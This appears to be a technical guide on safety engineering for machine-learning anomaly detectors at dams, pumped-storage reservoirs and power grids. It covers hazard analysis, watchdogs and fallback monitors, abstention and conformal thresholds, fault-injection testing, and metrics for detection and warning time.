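Failure mode analysis works well for the dam itself. For the software and the people around it, engineers can add System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding ways a plant can go out of control even if every component works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, which for a pump-filled reservoir might be "water stands above the lowest point of the wall". A failed sensor is only one possible cause of this hazard. The corresponding constraint is that the water must stay below that point.

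Next, the team draws who controls what and what information each controller receives. It then takes each command and looks for circumstances in which the command could cause a hazard. For "stop the pumps", there are four ways this can happen:

- The operator doesn't give the command when the reservoir is overfilling.
- The operator gives it when stopping does harm.
- The command comes too late.
- The stop ends too soon, because someone restarts the pumps before checking the level.

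The handbook describes these four types as provably complete, but a team may still miss some of the circumstances in which they matter.

Suppose the reservoir goes outside the validated range and the detector correctly abstains, but its message goes to a data scientist's inbox, where nobody with authority over the pumps sees it. The diagram would quickly show that the message goes to someone who can't act on it. A search for failed components would miss the problem, because no component has failed.

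*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends STPA for systems with machine learning but acknowledges that it takes a lot of expert labour. Pavlovic and Simonovic (2016), in *Automated Control Flaw Generation Procedure*, used it to study the Cheakamus Dam in British Columbia, and Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, brought it into the risk assessment of a Finnish nuclear plant. These studies show that the method is practical for large plants, but not that it reduces accidents. Whichever method a team chooses, the Institution of Engineering and Technology suggests including a data scientist, who may know of failures the other members have never encountered.

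### Safe, dangerous, detected and undetected failures

Functional safety engineers classify failures by their consequences and by whether they are detected. In Rausand's definitions, a dangerous failure can leave a safety system unable to work when needed, while a safe failure cannot. A failure is detected if diagnostic tests or normal operation reveal it.

A pressure switch that should close a valve can fail dangerously or safely. If its contacts weld together, it can no longer trip, and this dangerous failure stays undetected until somebody tests the switch. If a self-test finds the weld and lights a warning lamp, the failure is dangerous but detected. If a wire breaks and the valve closes unnecessarily, the failure is safe, and the closed valve reveals it. A safe failure can also go unnoticed, but the protection still works.

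The share of dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics find is the diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

A watchdog, a separate timer that raises an alarm when new scores stop arriving, can greatly reduce the time a detector is out of action. Suppose the detector's scoring program hangs once every five years on average, and only a yearly test would reveal it. Each hang then lasts six months on average, so the detector is out of action about 10% of the time. If a watchdog catches 90% of hangs within minutes, the rest put the detector out of action only about 1% of the time.

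This scheme was made for equipment that breaks, and it fits an anomaly detector awkwardly. A working detector is silent most of the time, so silence doesn't show whether it is still working. The Bureau of Reclamation's risk team met the same problem at the arch dam. An earthquake strong enough to break the dam could also destroy every transmitter on the site, and the team feared that operators would not interpret the loss of data as a dam failure.

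The remedy is for the detector to report even when nothing is wrong. Every few minutes, it can send a message marked "normal", "abnormal" or "cannot judge", with the time of the newest reading it used. A missing message then counts as a fault. At the arch dam, operators could treat a loss of all signals just after an earthquake as a dam failure until someone confirms otherwise. However, regular messages, like the startup checks in the 2003 blackout, show only that the program is running. Sending a known test anomaly through the whole path from sensor input to control room gives better evidence that the system works.

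Missed events are harder to classify, because nothing in the detector has broken. A model that cannot recognise a slow leak will miss every similar leak, and a self-test will find no fault. Rausand calls this failure systematic, meaning that it has a definite cause and disappears only when someone changes the design, the procedures or another relevant factor. Adding a second copy of the same model doesn't help, because it will miss the same leaks. Diagnostic coverage can therefore be close to 100% for crashes but zero for missed events, which are the most important failures to detect.

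Engineers would normally class a false alarm as a safe failure, but it is unsafe if it makes a controller open a gate, or if repeated false alarms teach operators to ignore later alarms. Whether a failure is safe depends on what people and machines do with the detector's output, so an owner can't classify a detector's failures until they have decided its role.

### How detectors fail

| Failure mode | Usual cause | Sign | Effect |
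|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped output | The scoring program crashes or hangs | The time of the last score stops advancing | No alarm for any event |
| Stale data | A broken link keeps supplying the last value | A reading repeats to the last digit | Normal scores for a plant that has changed |
| Missed event | The event is unlike the training data, or the alarm threshold is too high | None at the time | People act late or not at all |
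| Late alarm | Long averaging periods or slow data | A long gap between the first change and the alarm, visible in the log | Too little time to act |
| Alarm flood | One disturbance upsets many readings | Dozens of alarms within minutes | Operators overlook the important one |
| Sensor fault taken for a plant fault | A loose cable or lost calibration | One instrument disagrees with its neighbours | A needless shutdown or release of water |
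| Plant fault taken for a sensor fault | Software or staff discard odd readings as bad data | Discarded readings cluster in one part of the plant | Damage continues without an alarm |
| Confident output outside the validated range | Drought, flood, new equipment or unusual switching | Inputs lie beyond the test data while scores look ordinary | False alarms or missed events, with no hint of doubt |
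| Drift | Ageing sensors or gradual changes in the plant | The average residual moves away from zero over months | More false alarms or, after retraining, missed deterioration |
| Fault shared with the backup | A common sensor, power supply, network or program | Often none until both fail | No protection when the plant needs it |

Teams can extend this list with the prompts that safety engineers use in hazard studies. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's examples include "none", "too much", "too late", "part of" and "other than". For an alarm, "none" covers stopped output and missed events, "too much" covers an alarm flood, and "part of" might cover an alarm that appears on the engineer's laptop but never reaches the control room.

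Plant faults and sensor faults can each be mistaken for the other because the evidence can look identical. If a piezometer reading jumps by three metres of water overnight, the instrument's cable may have failed or a crack may have opened in the foundation. Many data systems remove such jumps before the detector receives the readings, which reduces false alarms but may delete the first sign of damage. It is safer to keep the raw value, mark it as doubtful and have a technician take a manual reading by a set time.

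Readings can leave the validated range for reasons other than weather. The Institution of Engineering and Technology distinguishes between inputs expected in a model's intended use, inputs that appear when other equipment fails, and inputs supplied by an attacker. Historical test data mostly cover the first kind, but operators may need the detector most during a storm that has also disabled a third of the sensors.

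A backup can fail along with the detector if they share a fault, even if they use different methods. For example, a regression and a neural network will both be wrong if they use the same loose gauge. In a study with the US nuclear regulator, *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) name common causes that defeat diversity as a recognised weakness in safety work. Alarm logic can also turn two sensors into a single point of failure. At Taum Sauk, the alarm needed both high-level sensors to trigger, so either one could block it. Requiring sensors to agree reduces false alarms but makes missed events more likely.

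CISA advises operators to add an AI system's failure states to their existing safety procedures, along with steps for bypassing or replacing the system. Each row of the table therefore needs a named person and a first action. If the data is stale, the control room operator might switch to the fallback and call the technician on duty.

### No action is safe everywhere

Dams and grids seldom have an obvious safe state, unlike many machines. A factory press, for example, is safe with its power off, so its designers can make every detected failure cut the power.

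On 1 October 2020 the spillway gate at Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver lowered unexpectedly and released water into a canyon where people were fishing. According to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, the flow rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second and the river from 1.8 to 4 metres. There was no public warning, and a father and son died. Metro Vancouver, which owns the dam, named human error in programming the gate's control system as the clearest contributing factor. It had installed electronic control after the earlier mechanical system let the gate drop in 2001, trapping four fishermen.

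A detector that opens gates whenever it flags possible high water could cause the same kind of flood. Keeping the gates shut in a storm is no safer, because water may then rise over the dam and erode it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Operational Related Risks* (2019) cites a US database of cases in which spillways did not release water properly, including 25 incidents related to misoperation. The failure mode chapter warns that operators may also delay opening gates, even when the rules require it, because they know the water will flood people downstream.

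Loss of communication raises the same choice. In one scenario from *Potential Failure Mode Analysis*, a limit switch fails when the SCADA link drops, as one did in 1994, and an automatic gate opens fully. The rush of water destroys the access road, the operator can't reach the controls of the other gates in time, and the dam overflows anyway. Holding the gate where it is would usually be better, but a position that is safe for days in a dry week may become dangerous within an hour in a flood. "Hold position" therefore needs a time limit and someone who can reach the gate before the limit expires.

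On a grid, tripping a line moves its power onto other lines. Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 600 megawatts each and can each carry 1,000. If a detector wrongly trips one, the other has to carry 1,200 and may trip too. Overloads of this kind helped spread the 2003 blackout. Leaving a damaged line in service can also be dangerous, since a sagging or broken wire may start a fire or electrocute someone. Rausand notes that some systems are safe only under continuous control. A grid is one, because switching it off leaves hospitals and water pumps without power.

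For most learned detectors on a grid, the sensible response to failure is to leave the switches alone, alert the operator and let conventional relays continue to clear short circuits. At a dam, a simple rule outside the learned model can limit how far and how fast a gate moves, whatever anomaly score the model produces. Designers have to choose the failure response separately for each operating condition, since a response that suits a calm night may be the worst one in a flood.

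### A reservoir with 72 minutes to spare

An imaginary pumped-storage reservoir shows how to turn these decisions into numbers. Only pumps and rain fill it. When the pumps should stop, the water is still 0.6 metres below the lowest point of the wall. With the pumps running, it rises by 0.5 metres an hour:

time available = 0.6 m / 0.5 m per hour = 1.2 hours = 72 minutes

Suppose the level reading freezes just below the full mark, so the automatic stop never acts. The detector compares the measured level with a level calculated from the volume pumped, and its alarm threshold is a difference of 0.1 metres, which takes 12 minutes to develop. The detector computes a score every five minutes and raises an alarm only after two high scores in a row, which can add 10 minutes. Detection may therefore take 22 minutes. Halving the threshold would save six minutes but cause more false alarms.

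The alarm shows that two figures disagree but not which is wrong, so the operators switch to the fallback, here a float gauge with its own cable, power supply and display. Someone then has to decide what to do, and the pumps have to shut down in sequence.

| Step | Minutes allowed | Total minutes | Rise above the full mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 22 | 22 | 0.18 m |
| Switching to the fallback | 10 | 32 | 0.27 m |
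| Human decision | 20 | 52 | 0.43 m |
| Stopping the pumps | 8 | 60 | 0.50 m |
| Margin | 12 | 72 | 0.60 m |

These allowances are illustrative. An owner should replace them with times from drills, using the slow results rather than the average, because a night operator who is also dealing with a turbine fault may need far longer than 20 minutes.

If the wall has settled by 0.1 metres since the last survey, the 12-minute margin is gone. The Bureau of Reclamation notes that staff at Taum Sauk overlooked settlement when they reset the level sensors. Running an extra pump, so that the water rises at 0.75 metres an hour, would cut the available time to 48 minutes. The residual would reach the threshold four minutes sooner, but the whole response would still take 56 minutes. The owner would have to ban that combination of pumps near the full mark or find a faster response.

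The safe state is easier to choose here than at a river dam because stopping the pumps floods nobody. An unnecessary stop only means storing less energy and calling the grid operator, who has to balance the sudden drop in demand. The pump controller can therefore stop the pumps automatically if nobody has decided within 30 minutes of the alarm. An operator should be able to cancel this timer only after entering a reading from the float gauge. As a final safeguard, a separate float switch can cut the pumps at 0.45 metres above the full mark, which the water reaches after 54 minutes. Even if the shutdown took eight minutes, the pumps would stop 10 minutes before the water reached the top.

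The detector's role is to give an alarm that people must answer, and the plant stays safe without the detector. Each part of the plan becomes a requirement with a condition, an action and a time limit, much like the constraints in the *STPA Handbook*.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| With the pumps running and the level reading frozen, the detector raises an alarm within 22 minutes | Freeze the reading in a simulation, at several levels and with every permitted set of pumps |
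| A separate alarm sounds within 10 minutes of the last valid score | Hang the scoring program but leave its server running |
| Operators have a float gauge reading within 10 minutes of either alarm | Switch off the detector's server, network and power, then time the shift team |
| An operator stops the pumps, or records a reason to continue, within a further 20 minutes | Run unannounced exercises, some of them at night |
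| Without a decision, the controller orders a stop 30 minutes after the alarm, and the pumps stop within 8 minutes | Leave a test alarm unanswered |
| Outside its validated range, the detector shows "cannot judge" and never "normal" | Feed in levels and pumping rates beyond the range |
| The float switch stops the pumps with the detector switched off | Wet the switch, and survey its height against the lowest point of the wall |

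The owner should also limit unnecessary stops, perhaps to four a year, because operators who lose a night's pumping every week will look for a way to disable the timer. If the system fails one of the timed tests, the owner could improve the software or, for example, lower the full mark by 0.1 metres, which would give everyone another 12 minutes.

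## Building a fallback and testing it with injected faults

The reservoir plan works only if a check catches the detector's failure and a fallback, either simpler monitoring or a manual procedure, is ready to take over. Engineers can build the check and the fallback from familiar parts such as timers, limits and spare gauges. Each part catches some failures and misses others, so the owner has to combine several and test the combination by deliberately injecting faults.

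### The alive signal

The detector's regular status message can serve as an alive signal if it contains a counter that rises by one with each score. The watchdog timer, on separate hardware, restarts only when a new counter value arrives, because a faulty network device can keep repeating the last message it received.

If the detector sends a message every five minutes and the alarm must sound within 10 minutes of the last valid score, a nine-minute timeout allows a message to be almost four minutes late. A single lost message would still set off the alarm, because the next one isn't due until 10 minutes after the last one received. The owner can either send messages more often or accept an occasional nuisance alarm.

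The detector's code should send the message as the last step of scoring, because a separate part of the program may keep sending it after the scoring has frozen. The timer can fail too, so engineers usually wire it to a relay that needs power to hold the alarm off, and the alarm sounds if the timer loses power.

An alive signal catches crashes, hangs and broken links. It misses a detector that runs on time and produces wrong scores.

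### Checks on the data

A few lines of ordinary code can check each reading before the model uses it. An age check subtracts the time the sensor took the reading from the current time, and rejects the reading if it is too old. This check fails if a device along the way replaces the original timestamp with its own, because a stale reading then looks fresh. A fast clock at the sensor end can also make old readings look fresh. If that clock is 20 minutes ahead, a reading that is 25 minutes old appears to be five minutes old. The check should also reject readings with future timestamps, which can reveal a fast clock.

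A check for frozen readings has to take account of what the plant is doing. Two identical readings in a row may be genuine when the pumps are off, but they are suspicious when the pumps are raising the reservoir by 0.5 metres an hour, because the level should then change by about 42 millimetres every five minutes. Similarly, a jump of 300 millimetres in five minutes is impossible if the pumps can add only about 60.

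None of these checks catches a slow bias. A sensor that drifts by one millimetre a day passes all of them and is 100 millimetres out after 100 days.

Software often fills gaps in the data with the last good value, which can keep both the model and the operators from detecting a fault. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks next-day production forecasts at the French electricity producer EDF. In the data from thermal power stations, 28% of labelled days had at least one missing value. The researchers kept the gaps because a gap can itself be a sign of trouble.

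### Fixed limits and independent sensors

A fixed limit in the plant's controller should work regardless of the model's output. The simplest arrangement raises an alarm when a reading reaches the limit or the model detects an anomaly, so the model can add alarms but never cancel them. The model's network account should not have permission to change the limit. The fixed limit protects against a model that wrongly reports normal conditions during an extreme event. It does not catch problems that develop below the limit or those hidden by a sensor that reads too low.

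A controller needs a second sensor to detect a bad one, but two sensors that disagree don't show which is right. With three, it can use the middle value, which a single bad reading can't move far. Using the middle value would not have prevented the failure at Taum Sauk, where all three sensors came loose together.

Two sensors are much more likely to fail together if some failures have a shared cause. Suppose each is out of action 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are out 0.01% of the time. If one failure in 10 affects both, that rises to about 0.1%. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor over identical copies. At a reservoir, for example, a float gauge and a pressure sensor make a better pair than two pressure sensors on the same pipe. Identical copies of software also share faults. According to *GURU* (2026), experience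 in nuclear plants suggests that these shared faults are the main worry and that differently designed systems are the established defence.

### Handing over to a simpler monitor

The standard design for handing control to a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* credits to Sha (2001). It has a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches to the simple one when the plant nears the limits of safe operation. The design was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

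For an anomaly detector, the learned model takes the high-performance role, and the fallback is a simple monitor, such as a classical regression at a dam or a fixed temperature limit on a transformer. After each score, the decision module verifies that the alive signal is present, the data checks have passed and conditions lie within the validated range. If any of these fails, the module marks the detector as unavailable, puts the simple monitor's output on the main screen and displays the reason to the operator. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module switches back only once the system is safe and stable. A control room might require an hour of passed checks and an operator's agreement before switching back, because a display that keeps switching between monitors is worse than either monitor alone.

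Unlike a gate, which can take commands from only one controller at a time, an operator can receive alarms from two monitors. It is therefore usually better to run the simple monitor all the time and have the decision module withdraw only the learned one. This produces some extra false alarms, but nobody has to start the fallback in an emergency, and operators stay familiar with it.

The plant has less protection while it relies on the fallback, because the simple monitor can't find everything the learned detector finds. If it could, the owner wouldn't need the learned detector. The owner should compensate, for example with daily inspections or a lower water level, and set a date by which the learned detector must be working again.

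Components drawn as separate boxes on a diagram aren't necessarily independent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that using Simplex doesn't by itself qualify a system for a safety integrity level. Engineers must still examine shared sensors, power, processors, communications and clocks, and show that the decision module reacts early enough for the fallback to keep the plant safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats such runtime protection as a complement to testing before use, which supplies the thresholds and known failure modes that the decision module needs.

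### When the detector should abstain

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives two reasons for a model to abstain. One is ambiguity, where similar readings have sometimes been normal and sometimes not. The other is novelty, where the model was trained on little or no data like the current readings.

*Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) presents a way to handle ambiguous images from two plants where mirrors heat molten salt at the top of a tower. Infrared cameras monitor the tubes that carry the salt for blockages and damage. The detector uses two thresholds. It labels images that score below the lower one normal and those above the upper one abnormal, and leaves the rest to an expert.

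To choose the thresholds, they tried many pairs on labelled images. They kept only pairs for which a statistical test supported a false alarm rate of at most 10%, with 90% confidence, and then chose the pair with the lowest combined rate of errors and abstentions. If no pair passes, the detector abstains on every image, which is a sensible way to fail. The false alarm rate stayed under control during five months of use at one plant and six at the other, with few abstentions. However, a 10% limit is generous, since it allows 12 false alarms a day with an image every five minutes for 10 hours.

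Two thresholds can miss new conditions, because readings from an unfamiliar drought may score low and pass as normal. Engineers therefore need a separate test of how far current conditions are from those in the training data.

### A distance-based test

Ordinary distance is a poor measure here, because metres of water and degrees of temperature aren't comparable and the two often change together. The Mahalanobis distance D corrects for both problems:

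D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of today's conditions and μ is the list of their averages in the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each condition varies and how closely each pair moves together. For just two conditions, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from average, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them.

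Suppose a reservoir is usually low when the water is warm and full when it is cold, so that r is −0.8. On a late summer day the level is 1.5 standard deviations below average and the temperature is 1.5 above, so D² is 2.5. On a dry winter day the level is just as low but the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations below average, so D² is 22.5. If the training data roughly follow a bell curve, D² exceeds 9.2 on only 1% of ordinary days. The detector should therefore abstain on the winter day, even though neither value is unusual on its own.

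The test assumes that normal conditions form a single cluster around the average. A pumped-storage plant has at least three clusters, for pumping, generating and standing idle, and the average of all three may be a condition that never occurs. Engineers can instead measure the distance separately for each mode, or to the most similar past days.

The test for unfamiliar conditions should use only inputs that drive the plant's behavior, such as water level, temperature and pump status. If it also includes seepage flow, a serious leak will look unfamiliar, and the detector may report "cannot judge" when it should raise an alarm.

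### Conformal prediction

Real plant data seldom follow a bell curve in their extremes, which is where the cut-off lies. Conformal prediction takes the cut-off from past scores without assuming any particular shape. Engineers first collect n scores from a normal period that they did not use to train the model. For each new score they calculate

p = (1 + number of past scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

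and flag the reading if p is no greater than α, the false alarm rate they can tolerate. With 999 past scores, of which only four are as large as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If α is 0.01, the reading is flagged. The same calculation works for the distance D, where a flag means "cannot judge", and for the size of a residual, where it means an alarm.

If the new reading is normal like the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top 10.

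Low false alarm rates require a lot of data, since p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past scores. A detector that scores every five minutes produces about 105,000 scores a year, so an α of 0.01 allows about 1,050 false alarms a year. To limit these to one a year, engineers need at least 105,000 past scores, or a full year of normal operation. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector could satisfy it and still miss every leak.

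### Why a changing plant breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that past and new scores are exchangeable, which means their joint probability is the same in any order. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains that time series typically violate this assumption. Each reading depends on earlier ones, and the pattern can shift over time. A new pump, an ageing sensor or a drought makes this year's scores different from last year's, so a new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the past ones.

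Even a modest shift in the residuals has a large effect on the false alarm rate. Suppose the residuals follow a bell curve and engineers set an upper threshold that 1% of them exceed. If sensor drift then raises every residual by one standard deviation, about 9% exceed it. If drift lowers them by the same amount, there are hardly any false alarms, but real events are harder to detect.

Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply a weaker guarantee that survives such changes:

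false alarm rate ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (W + 1)

Each past score i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and W is the sum of the weights. The term dᵢ measures how much the probabilities would change if the new score swapped places with past score i. If the scores are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the original guarantee holds. Nobody can measure dᵢ directly in a working plant, so the formula is mainly useful as a reason to give more weight to past readings from similar conditions.

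The method learns the weights as it runs. Calibration error measures how far actual false alarm rates are from their target rates. On seven public datasets, with one of the forecasting models tested, the method had an average calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.038 for ordinary conformal prediction and 0.075 for a bell-curve threshold.

However, the method flags the start of an anomaly and then quickly adapts to it, which is a serious drawback for safety monitoring. At a dam, a lasting leak would soon count as normal, which is also the risk with frequent retraining. Martinez Gil and colleagues regard the quick adaptation as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. An owner who uses such a method should keep the alarm on and stop the adaptation until an engineer clears the alarm.

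Another approach, in *SPACE* (2026), assumes exchangeability only since the plant's last change of operating regime. This is more realistic, but it depends on detecting the change, and few scores are available just after one. Statistical tests can also check whether the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be while the assumption holds. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that a drastic change can leave the p-values looking perfectly even, so an even spread is weak evidence that the plant has not changed.

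### How well these tests recognise unfamiliar conditions

Researchers usually grade such tests by AUROC, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines as the chance that an unfamiliar input scores higher than a familiar one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUROC of 1.

Results vary widely with the method. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on half the categories in each of 13 datasets and checked whether eight kinds of test could detect inputs from the other half. Most performed poorly, but those that modelled the network's internal features, which include distance-based tests, did better.

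*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) reports a similar gap. On single-sensor series that were unfamiliar but fairly similar to the training data, the classifier's own confidence scored 0.54, barely better than chance. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.92, and the paper's new method scored 0.94. But the unfamiliar series came from other datasets, and Gungor and colleagues consider detecting those much easier than detecting something new from the same sensors, such as a dam's readings in its first severe drought. Many of the datasets also record handwriting, heartbeats and the like, so the scores are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on power equipment.

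Studies from the energy industry mostly show how a detector performs when it doesn't abstain. When EDF's detector moved from its original data to a separate set from thermal power stations, a score that combines precision and recall fell by about 34%, from 0.84 to 0.56. A simpler method's score fell by 53%. These percentages are rough because the thermal set contained only 12 anomalies, but in daily use, too, most false alarms came from events unlike the training data. At the solar plants, a model trained on one tower did worse on the other, and training on both gave no improvement.

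Owners therefore can't judge from published scores whether a test will recognise unfamiliar conditions at a particular site. They can check by withholding some conditions from the training data, as *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) does with certain loads on a rotating machine. A dam owner could leave out the driest year and measure the share of its days that the detector marks "cannot judge". If it marks only 40%, operators need another rule for droughts, such as a fixed water level below which the fallback takes over.

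### Choosing the faults

Fault injection checks whether all these parts work together. The faults should resemble those that occur in real sensors, networks and computers. The tests should also include real emergencies, because a frozen level sensor that is harmless in quiet conditions is dangerous while the reservoir is overfilling.

| Fault | How engineers inject it | Response to look for |
|---|---|---|
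| Frozen sensor | Repeat the last reading while the pumps run | An alarm or "cannot judge", never "normal" |
| Biased sensor | Add a fixed or slowly growing offset | An alarm before the offset uses up the safety margin |
| Noisy sensor | Add random variation in several sizes | Few false alarms, and a real overfill still raises one |
| Missing sensor | Disconnect the signal | "Cannot judge", with no invented values |
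| Clock error | Move one clock forward, then back | "Cannot judge", and a message naming the clock |
| Lost communications | Unplug the link, then delay it | An alarm from the separate timer |
| Crashed model | Stop the program, then hang it with the server running | An alarm from the timer, and the fallback on screen |
| Several at once | Cut a power supply that a sensor and the link share | The pumps still stop in time |

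In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) show why accuracy on clean data can't replace such tests. They injected eight kinds of sensor fault, including drift, noise, spikes, stuck readings and gaps, into forecasting models' inputs, then divided each model's error with the fault by its error without it. A result of 2 means the fault doubled the error. On data from a wind turbine, two models were slightly more accurate than a third when the sensors worked, but the third had the lowest error under its worst fault. On transformer data, a large ready-made model called Chronos-2 deteriorated more than any other.

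A detector based on residuals inherits these errors because its residuals are calculated from the forecast. Training the models on similar faults helped reliably on the road traffic data but not on the wind turbine data. Windmann and colleagues caution that they tested only one fault at a time and that their scores can't be used to certify a system as safe. An owner should adjust the size of each injected fault to match the site's maintenance records.

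Tests should also vary where a fault occurs and how long it lasts. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) does both, so that a diagnostic model can't succeed by memorising a single location. It also changes the operating data while every sensor remains healthy, to check that the model can distinguish a change in the plant from a faulty sensor.

Each series of tests needs some runs with no fault. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which uses simulated control tasks, one detector scored 0.675 on fault-free runs, where chance would give 0.5. A score that rises with time can produce this result, because the researchers label the later part of each run as faulty. The benchmark also shows that easy faults make a detector look better than it is. One method scored 0.999 on simple noise, while two others were close to chance across the whole set of tests.

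### From simulation to the live site

CISA recommends starting with quick, rough tests, moving on to realistic equipment that isn't in service, and only then testing in production. Simulation suits large numbers of runs. Testing seven kinds of fault at three severities under four operating conditions takes 84 single-fault tests and 756 tests of two faults at once, all of which a computer can run overnight. Engineers can then choose perhaps 20 of the worst for the next stage, along with combinations of faults that share a cause, such as lightning or a failed power supply.

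In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller, network equipment and alarm screen connect to a computer that simulates the water and the pumps. The controller receives the same electrical signals as it would on site, so the test can expose slow networks, wiring errors and unsynchronized clocks. Operators should take part, because those on a night shift may not understand a message that made sense to its programmer.

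The live site needs only a few tests, to check what the laboratory can't reproduce. The reservoir should be well below full, with a technician at the manual stop and a written condition for ending the test early. Engineers might make the scoring program hang, disconnect one level sensor and wet the float switch. Afterwards, a second person should confirm that every setting is back to normal. In 2003 an analyst at MISO, a grid coordinator, forgot to restore one trigger, and its state estimator didn't run automatically for hours.

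### Pass criteria and sample results

The owner should write the pass criteria before the first test, because it is tempting to excuse bad results afterward. For each fault, even the slowest run must meet the time limit. The screen must never show "normal" when the detector is unfit to judge. Alerts about any real emergency in the test must still reach the operators in time, and runs without faults must stay within the agreed number of false alarms. After the fault ends, the detector may return to service only through the agreed procedure.

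The results below are illustrative. They are for the imaginary reservoir, with the water rising at 0.5 metres an hour.

| Injected fault | Stage | Runs | Pass criterion | Worst result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level reading frozen | Simulation | 60 | Alarm within 22 minutes | 21 minutes | Pass |
| Level bias growing by 1 cm a day | Simulation | 30 | Alarm before the bias reaches 10 cm | No alarm | Fail |
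| Noisy level reading | Simulation | 30 | At most one false alarm in 24 hours | One | Pass |
| Level signal missing | Hardware in the loop | 30 | "Cannot judge" within 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Pass |
| Sensor clock 20 minutes fast | Hardware in the loop | 10 | "Cannot judge" within 10 minutes | "Normal" throughout | Fail |
| Link to control room lost | Hardware in the loop | 30 | Timer alarm within 10 minutes | 9 minutes | Pass |
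| Level frozen and link lost | Hardware in the loop | 20 | Pumps stop before the water is 0.55 m above the full mark | 0.52 m | Pass |
| Scoring program hung | Live site | 3 | Timer alarm within 10 minutes | 9 minutes | Pass |

The two failures need different fixes. The detector missed the growing bias because it restarts its calculation every night from the measured level, which already includes the previous day's error. A weekly comparison with the float gauge would catch the bias before it reached 10 centimetres, whereas lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't help much. The clock fault needs only a small code change to reject readings with future timestamps. After either change, engineers should repeat the whole series of tests, because a repair can break something that worked before.

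If a system passes 30 varied tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 10% of the time under similar conditions. Running the same simulation 30 times would show no more than running it once. Three runs at the live site mainly confirm that the wiring there matches the laboratory's.

### Manipulated data

Most checks on sensor data assume that errors are accidental, so they may miss data that someone has deliberately altered. Studies in Saman Zonouz's laboratory have shown that false or manipulated data can mislead AI systems for the grid, according to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). Attackers can also target the software these systems depend on. Zonouz argues that the aim should be a grid that keeps operating safely even when an AI system fails or is attacked, since no AI system can be made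 immune.

Better anomaly detection can't fully solve this problem, because the detector can analyze only the data it receives. Operators need at least one measurement of each critical quantity that doesn't pass through the same network, such as a reading from the reservoir's float gauge or one a technician takes by eye.

The owner can test this protection without imitating an attack. In an exercise, the trainer tells the shift team that they can no longer trust anything on the main network, and asks for the water level and a decision about the pumps. The team passes if they can give both using only the independent instruments, before the reservoir could reach an unsafe level.

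## Measuring detection, false alarms and warning time

Fault injection shows how a detector responds to faults that engineers anticipated. Before relying on the detector, an owner also needs to know what share of real events it catches, how early it catches them and how often it raises false alarms. Most research papers instead report the F1 score, and for years many of them calculated it in a way that gave random guessing high scores.

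### Counting readings and counting events

Suppose a detector scores one reading every five minutes for 35 days, or about 10,000 readings. Four events occur. One lasts 70 readings and the other three last 10 each, so 100 readings are anomalous. The detector misses the three short events. It also misses the first 10 readings of the long event but flags the remaining 60. It flags 60 normal readings as well, in six bursts.

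| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged readings that are anomalous | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| Recall | Share of anomalous readings that the detector flags | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.55 |
| Event-level recall | Share of events with at least one flag | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| False alarms per year | Separate false alarms, scaled up to a year | 6 × 365/35 = about 63 |
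| Time to detection | Time from the start of an event to its first alarm | 50 minutes |

At the imaginary pumped-storage reservoir, detection must take no more than 22 minutes. An alarm after 50 minutes is useless, so all four events count as missed, which a reader could not tell from the F1 score of 0.55.

A safety decision requires the share of events detected in time, the number of false alarms a year and the range of detection times, calculated separately for each type of event and operating condition. The slowest detections matter more than the average. The share of events not detected in time is also used to calculate the probability of failure on demand, but a handful of test events gives only a rough estimate of that share.

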